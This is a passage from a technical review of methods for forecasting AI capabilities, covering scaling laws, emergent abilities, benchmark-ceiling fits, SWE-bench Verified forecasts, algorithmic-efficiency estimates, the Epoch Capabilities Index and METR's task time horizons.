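Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, with a low of 0.5 on a set of science questions and a high of 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the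 second.

Two differences between the studies may explain their disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 20 in the main comparison, so that compute alone described a model's scale. Bhagia and colleagues varied that ratio and extrapolated much further. By the 6 × N × D rule, their two target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder.

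Even the largest Apple run, at around 4 × 10²² FLOP, used only about 1/12,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4. The results also depend on the training data. Models trained instead on a dataset of general web text scored at chance level on the mathematics and programming tests. All these formulas describe models straight after pretraining, whereas frontier developers test and sell models after extensive further training.

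### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Extrapolation from small models would fail if some abilities were entirely absent below a certain scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply, and called such abilities "emergent". Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by some 450 authors. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, scores rose gradually on tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation, but jumped at particular scales on tasks with several steps or strict scoring rules.

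Strict scoring can by itself make test scores jump, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues. For example, if an arithmetic answer has five digits and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, independently, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 77% of the time. A researcher who records only complete answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden rise, even though accuracy per digit improves steadily.

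The argument does not cover every case. Krajewski and colleagues cite work by Du and colleagues (2024) that links some breaks to thresholds in the loss, so these breaks may be real changes in how performance depends on scale. Also, a program with one wrong line may be useless to someone who needs the complete answer, and the jump from mostly failing to mostly working is then a real change in what the model can do, whatever the metric. Forecasters can still apply the argument by tracking a gradual measure, such as accuracy per step, and calculating from it when complete solutions will become common.

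That calculation is difficult, especially for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the difficulty to the probability that a model assigns to the incorrect choices (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each alternative. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the strongest wrong answer 0.15, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.30 but that wrong answer 0.35, perhaps because it has learned a common misconception. Its loss is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a researcher would need to know how scale affects the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one.

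### Fitting a curve to models from different developers

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted curves to published results and tested how well they predicted the scores of models with ten times more compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average, so forecasts of a combined score are more reliable than forecasts of any one ability.

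A curve of this kind treats all compute as equivalent, although some developers get much more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by adding an intermediate quantity. They assume that each model m has a short list of general capabilities, S, that determines its results on all benchmarks. The relationship has three parts:

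- Bᵢ,ₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ: the result of model m on a standard benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities.
- Sₘ ≈ θ_f log Cₘ + ν_f: within one model family f, the capabilities rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Each family has its own slope θ and starting level ν.
- σ⁻¹(Eₘ) ≈ β · Sₘ + α: the error rate on a new, more complex task follows a sigmoid curve in the same capabilities. The symbol σ⁻¹ stands for the inverse of the sigmoid, which turns the curve into a straight line.

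A family here means a set of models trained by similar methods at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find the capabilities, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the results of 77 models from 21 families. This technique finds the weighted averages of the scores, called components, that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first resembles general ability, since it draws on all the benchmarks, while the others emphasise reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with log compute.

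Ruan and colleagues also used this approach to examine emergence. They argued that earlier studies had used too few models. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump. They took four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, fitted their curve to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would score. The predictions were accurate even though many of the weaker models performed poorly, whereas predictions from compute alone were much worse. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate for these models too, which makes it less likely that the researchers had chosen a curve to suit the data.

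They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The prediction was accurate, but it was tested on only one or two held-out models per benchmark. A more basic limitation for year-ahead forecasts is that the method needs the new model's results on the standard benchmarks. Once a developer has released a model and published a few scores, an outsider can estimate others. Before that, the outsider needs a separate forecast of S, and a forecast based on one existing family would miss improvements in training methods.

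### Whether a fitted ceiling holds for later models

Two models with the same pretraining can score very differently after further training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted a sigmoid curve that 98% of the models should stay below, then tested whether it held for models released later.

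The main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the ceiling in one period and checked it in the next. On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, which test knowledge and reasoning), the share of later models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many later models exceeded the ceiling on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

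An error of 2 points can mean that twice as many later models exceed the ceiling as intended, 4% instead of 2%. A ceiling that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid, so the improvement from including compute was modest. The test periods were also only about three months apart, and the researchers checked each ceiling only within the range of compute they had already observed. A year-ahead forecast has to cover a longer interval and larger training runs.

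In a second check covering a longer period, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 further open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best results on most tasks were still below the old ceilings, with mathematics again the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the course of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. These figures hold the number of parameters constant, not compute, so part of the rise may come from training small models on more data. Even so, a forecast that assumed a fixed relationship between model size and mathematics scores would have been badly wrong.

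### Release date or compute

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several forecasting methods on the same data and focused on the best models instead of the average. The forecasts started from either a model's pretraining compute or its release date. For models trained on unusually large amounts of data, the paper replaced the actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss.

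For each of the two inputs, one method predicted the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid curve. Two others first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a score with a sigmoid. One of these used PC-1, the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' method. The other used the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users choose the better of two models' answers. This made six methods in total.

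The backtest used 38 models and the same six benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues. Pimpale and colleagues ordered the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points, an average that gives large errors extra weight.

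| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute on both indirect routes and slightly worse on the direct one. The researchers suggest that release date captures both growth in compute and improvements in algorithms, while compute captures only the first. Release date works this way mainly for frontier models. In a separate test on all 38 models, with each variable fed directly into the final sigmoid, compute predicted scores better than release date, with an error of 10.2 points versus 14.6. Small and large models come out in the same month, so release date doesn't reflect the difference between them.

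The ranking of the methods is less certain than the table may suggest, because each test group had few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The date methods assume that the trend in compute and algorithms will continue. If a chip shortage slowed training runs, their forecasts would be too high.

### The forecast for SWE-bench Verified

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then test scores from Elo, although PC-1 had done better than Elo in the backtest. Nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1, and few developers still disclosed training compute.

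Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes a set of automated tests. Scores depend strongly on elicitation. With a simple harness that provided two command-line tools and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public harness, it solved 62.2%.

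The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. They expected a score of 54% with the simple harness, based on their own tests of 17 models, and 87% with the best available elicitation, based on these tests and the public leaderboard. In the second forecast, scores would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The researchers warned that both forecasts might be too low, because most models in the data dated from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

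By January 2026, the best published scores were 80.9%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and 80.0%, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in December. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtest. The low forecast was about 20 points too low, since the best models scored about 74% with the minimal harness that the benchmark's maintainers use. That harness allowed more steps than the one in the study, so this comparison is approximate. But the difference between simple and elaborate harnesses had clearly shrunk, probably because developers had begun to train models directly on long programming tasks with tools. A forecast based on how much elicitation helped old models can miss such a change.

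Part of the error in the high forecast may come from the benchmark itself. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed to solve, as described by Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The fitted curve allowed for scores up to 100%, but a model that failed all of these problems and solved everything else would score about 84%, so good programming alone could not be expected to reach the forecast of 87%.

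The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, so a result near 80% could overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. The forecast can still be checked against the published scores, but they are weaker evidence of programming ability than they first appear.

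Pimpale and colleagues made similar forecasts for two other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected scores of 55% and 66% in January 2026. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, they expected models to match the human expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is of little use for planning, but it fairly reflects the uncertainty of a fit to only eight models.

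### Effective compute and better algorithms

Like release date, effective compute takes account of improvements in training methods. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same result, then after t years a run of C operations has an effective compute of

C × gᵗ.

Ruan and colleagues similarly express any model's ability as the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. The difficulty is estimating g, for which published values range from about 3 to 60.

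The lowest estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by an overlapping team, used combined benchmark scores, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated a factor of about 6. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's benchmark results has fallen, and estimated factors between 16 and 60.

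These studies measure different things. Loss on ordinary text reflects improvements in pretraining but little of the effect of later training. Benchmark scores include the effects of reinforcement learning and of training data chosen for particular tasks. If the compute figure covers only pretraining, as it does in Pimpale and colleagues' data, any gain from using more compute on reinforcement learning also looks like greater efficiency.

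Scher's figures describe how fast developers can reproduce an existing level of ability with less compute. Later developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the estimate leaves out the large model's compute. Nobody can use this method to reach a level no model has reached. The high estimates are therefore more relevant to how soon models trained with less compute will catch up than to how good the best model will be in a year.

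The choice of task also matters. The ceilings for 13-billion-parameter models rose far more in mathematics than in knowledge. Scale matters too, because if a new method changes the exponent in a scaling law, the compute it saves grows with the size of the training run, and no single value of g applies to both small and large models.

The disagreement matters little to a forecaster who extends a steady trend. A higher g means that effective compute has grown faster, but also that each doubling of it has added less to scores, and the two effects cancel. The forecasts differ only if the growth rate of training compute changes. The next table assumes that scores on some index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute has been growing by a factor of 5 a year. It shows the share of the usual yearly gain that would remain if training compute grew by a factor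 of only 2.5 a year (the recent growth rate of computing power from AI chip sales) or did not grow at all.

| Efficiency gain per year | Usual growth of effective compute | Gain if compute grows 2.5 times | Gain if compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 74% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 80% | 53% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 84% | 63% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 88% | 72% |

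Under the two lower estimates, which suit frontier models better, halving the growth factor of compute would reduce a year's progress by a fifth to a quarter. The reduction could be larger, because researchers also need compute for the experiments they run to find better algorithms.

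## The trend in a general capability index

To extend a trend in test scores, a forecaster needs a test that stays informative for several years, and few tests do. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, estimates that the language test GLUE separated strong models from weak ones for about two years and MMLU for about four. A capability index avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale, so the series continues when one of them saturates.

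### How quickly FrontierMath saturated

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

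The early and late scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so corrections can raise scores even if the models haven't improved. In April, Tech Jack Solutions listed a score of 40% for GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger variant of GPT-5.5, but noted that it could not confirm who had run the test. Two months later the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set. The test settings may also have differed, but a line from 5% to 98% would clearly reflect both progress in the models and corrections to the test.

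Percentage scores would be a poor basis for a long trend even if the problems never changed. A hard test cannot distinguish a bad model from a much worse one, because both score near 0%, and frontier models now go from near 0% to saturating the test within months.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, borrowed an idea from chess, where puzzles can have ratings on the same scale as players. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

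score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from the previous section. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how fast the score rises around that point. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

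For calculations by hand, it is easier to turn the formula round. If p is the score, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b × (C_m − D_b).

The left side is the log-odds of success. It is −2 for a score of 12%, −1 for 27%, 0 for 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%.

Suppose models A and B have both taken benchmark X, which has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A scored 73%, so its capability is 1, and B scored 88%, so its capability is 2. Only A has taken benchmark Y, where it scored 27%. If results from other models suggest a slope of 2 for Y, then −1 = 2 × (1 − D), so Y's difficulty, D, is 1.5. The formula predicts that B would score σ(2 × (2 − 1.5)) = σ(1), or 73%, on Y.

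| | Benchmark X (slope 1, difficulty 0) | Benchmark Y (slope 2, difficulty 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (capability 2) | 88% | 73% (predicted) |

The prediction depends on the slope. With a slope of 1, A's result would put Y's difficulty at 2 and B's predicted score at only 50%. Predictions are therefore unreliable for a new benchmark that only a few models have taken. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

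The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. A program then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the data cannot determine where zero is on the scale or how large a unit is. The researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They used neither release dates nor training compute in the fit, so any steady rise in capability over time is not built into the method.

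The fitted formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. The program had used these same scores to fit the formula, so the percentages are a weaker test than predictions of new results would be.

Since October 2025, Epoch AI has published a regularly updated version of the paper's index, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

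### The series since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that set a record on release, with the scores Epoch AI published using data from 1 September 2026. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
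| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models. The company's progress has been faster on that version.

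In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The September 2026 analysis divides the models by type instead. The rate is 14 points a year for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for the others.

The figure of 8 points depends heavily on models older than GPT-4. The record rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the earlier growth came between December 2021, when DeepMind's Gopher scored 104, and March 2023. Few of the benchmarks suit such old models, and the interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

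### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress by fitting two straight lines to the frontier models' scores, with the date of the change estimated from the data. The best fit placed the change in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. They then tested the method on artificial data. When progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of runs without one, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The researchers therefore recommend using it only as a warning that needs further evidence.

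In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, measured how well the curve predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data ended. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the ECI, on METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, and on an index of mathematics tests.

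The two lines differ in level as well as slope. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line started almost 5 points above the other. This gap may explain why Ho and colleagues' break falls in April, five months before the first reasoning model came out. If the fit requires the two lines to meet at the break, as such fits usually do, a sudden jump makes the steeper line start too early.

The test is of limited use to a forecaster for two reasons. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the winning pair of straight lines, and they would give higher forecasts for a year ahead. The pair of lines also relies on a division that nobody could have known about before September 2024, so it would not have helped anyone predict the change.

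The fourth measure in the comparison, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each task and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a break in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in law or management may not have sped up as much.

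### How much old scores change

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia, a site that charts the data, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points. Between an edition published around the turn of the year and the September 2026 scores, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and o3-pro fell from 148.8 to 147.5. Scores far from the two fixed points are less stable. For example, the small 2023 model LLaMA-7B rose from 91.4 to 96.0.

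The newest models' scores also change in the months after release. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in the week of its release, according to Tech Jack Solutions. By June its score was 160 and Claude Fable 5's was 161, according to ProPakistani. In the September table, the scores were 161.7 and 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro's rise of 2.7 points equals about ten weeks of progress at 14 points a year, although the model had not changed. A forecaster should therefore save the complete edition of the index used for a forecast, and not add new scores to an old series.

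### Forecasting with the index

In a simple backtest, Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose a difficult starting point, just before the first reasoning models came out. But the size of the error depends on which models are used to fit the line. With current ECI scores, a line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record-holder in summer 2024, rises by only 3 points a year and reaches 133 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, so this forecast would have been too low by more than a normal year's progress.

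They also forecast future capability. Frontier models had been improving by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, and extending that trend in a straight line gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. That is roughly 192 on the ECI, as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above the weak open models of 2023. The same line reaches about 164 eleven months after the starting date. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which puts progress two to three months ahead of the projection. The index rose by almost 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is within the paper's interval but near the top.

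Epoch AI's September trend line has had one test so far. The last record score in its data was Claude Fable 5's in June. For 3 September, the line was at 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra came out that day and scored 1.7 points above the line. For mid-November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the line is at 168, with an interval of about 164.5 to 174. For 1 January 2027, it is at 170, with an interval of 166 to 176. The analysts calculated the intervals by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around the line.

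Forecasters can also convert a forecast of the index into a forecast for one benchmark. On the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.5 (ECI 158.7) scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 (162.5) scored 88%. That is a rise in log-odds from 1.10 to 1.99, or 0.23 per ECI point. If the best model of early September reached the trend value of 165.3, its log-odds would be about 2.65 and its score 93%, or 40 of the 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42. This calculation is easier in hindsight, and a slope estimated from two models could have been far off. Still, the example shows why a single release can be enough to finish saturating a benchmark.

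All of these forecasts assume that the factors driving the trend, including growth in training compute, will continue. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year.

### Uneven abilities and training towards the test

Models differ in which tasks they do best, but a single number for each model implies that one which is better at mathematics is also better at everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol was only 1.4 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. In Kaliaperumal's comparison, however, it trailed by 15 points on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on large software projects, and led on tests of work in a command-line terminal. Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in 2025. Anthropic's newer models did better on programming than the formula predicted and worse on a test with images, while Google's did well on that test.

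They reply that the single number still predicts most scores well, which agrees with Ruan and colleagues' finding that one component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. This reply holds for forecasts of the general level of AI, but it is much weaker for forecasts of a particular ability. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The same update raised the score on a programming benchmark from 56.3% to 69.9%. Nobody could have derived the difference between these two gains from a general index. Someone who cares about one field can instead fit the formula to benchmarks from that field alone, as Epoch AI did for mathematics, if enough models have been tested on them.

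Developers also choose their training tasks with the benchmarks in mind. Kaliaperumal reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when the previous record was 7.8%. On Witness, a separate puzzle test, it was no better than Claude Fable 5 or the open model Kimi K3. These results would be consistent with Opus 5 having trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Its 97% score on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 is also suspicious, because OpenAI's audit had found that at least 16% of the problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model can still pass such a test if it writes the code in exactly the required form, which is much more likely if it saw the problem in training.

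Combining dozens of benchmarks reduces the effect of any one of them, so a developer who targets a single test gains little on the index. This doesn't help if developers target most of the tests at once, or if the whole collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues think it does. The choice of benchmarks also sets their weight, so splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence. These problems matter a great deal when using the index to judge how useful models will be at work, but less when only predicting the index, because developers will probably be under the same pressure to target benchmarks next year.

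### Points without a natural unit

The zero point of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. Equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in usefulness either, because their size depends on the S-shaped curve that the researchers assumed. A different curve could stretch part of the scale, and a trend that had been a straight line over time would then bend.

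Differences in points can still be compared with the gap between known models. Ho and colleagues find that a year's progress at their rate is about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Points can also be converted into benchmark scores. At 14 points a year, or 0.59 of the original units, if a model now scores 50% on a test as gently sloped as WinoGrande, its successor a year later would score 64%. On a test three times as steep, the successor would score 85%. Index points also correlate with the length of task a model can complete, and METR's data on task length also show an acceleration, of 40% from October 2024. This makes it less likely that the change of pace is purely due to the ECI's scale, though both measures rely heavily on programming tasks.

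### The choice of starting point

The last objection concerns the slope itself. The next table gives the average yearly rise from several possible starting models to Claude Fable 5.

| Starting model | Release | Average rise per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 16.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 14.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 13.4 |
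| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.9 |

Starting with GPT-4 averages a slow period and a fast one, giving a rate that fits neither. Starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the highest rate because the jump to reasoning models came shortly after it. The rates from the three later starting points differ by only 1.5 points a year, which is small next to the 9-point width of Epoch AI's prediction interval for September. The exact starting date therefore matters little for a one-year forecast, as long as it is after the jump.

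Whether the faster pace will last matters more. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Popst argues that it may be temporary because developers have been scaling up new and expensive training methods from a very low base, which allows rapid growth only until the methods become unaffordable. The index's trend line would then flatten. It had not done so by September 2026, as the records since o1-mini lie close to a straight line and GPT-6 Astra was above it. But a line fitted to past records could not have predicted the jump in 2024, and it would not predict a slowdown either.

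## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

Points on a capability index have no natural unit. METR avoids this problem by measuring capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, regardless of how long the model takes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

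### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's tasks are mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct. METR first pays software engineers to do the tasks and times their attempts. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and 2 hours average to 1 hour. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

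Each model then attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and the same scoring program. METR's original method fits a separate curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, p is the probability that the model succeeds, and α and β are fitted numbers. The left side is the log-odds of success, as in the formula for the capability index. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, increasing the time from 1 minute to 2 minutes lowers the log-odds as much as increasing it from 1 hour to 2 hours.

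Suppose a model has the following results.

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 2.8 |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 1.4 |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 0 |
| 256 minutes | 20% | −1.4 |

From each row to the next, task length quadruples and the log-odds fall by 1.4, so each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.7, which is β. At 64 minutes, or 2⁶, the log-odds are zero, so α is 6 × 0.7 = 4.2. The curve crosses 50% at 64 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes, which are the model's two time horizons. The formula also gives success rates for lengths that no task has, such as 128 minutes, where the log-odds would be −0.7 and the success rate 33%.

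The example resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study. That model had time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar problems, and a model that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

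### Two versions and a correction

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. The tasks came from three sources because, according to Second Thoughts, no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easiest source had 66 single steps of software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems. The remaining 7 were AI research problems from RE-Bench, on which a human expert has eight hours to make progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years.

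In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, for which it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both versions, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent replication would be.

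In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

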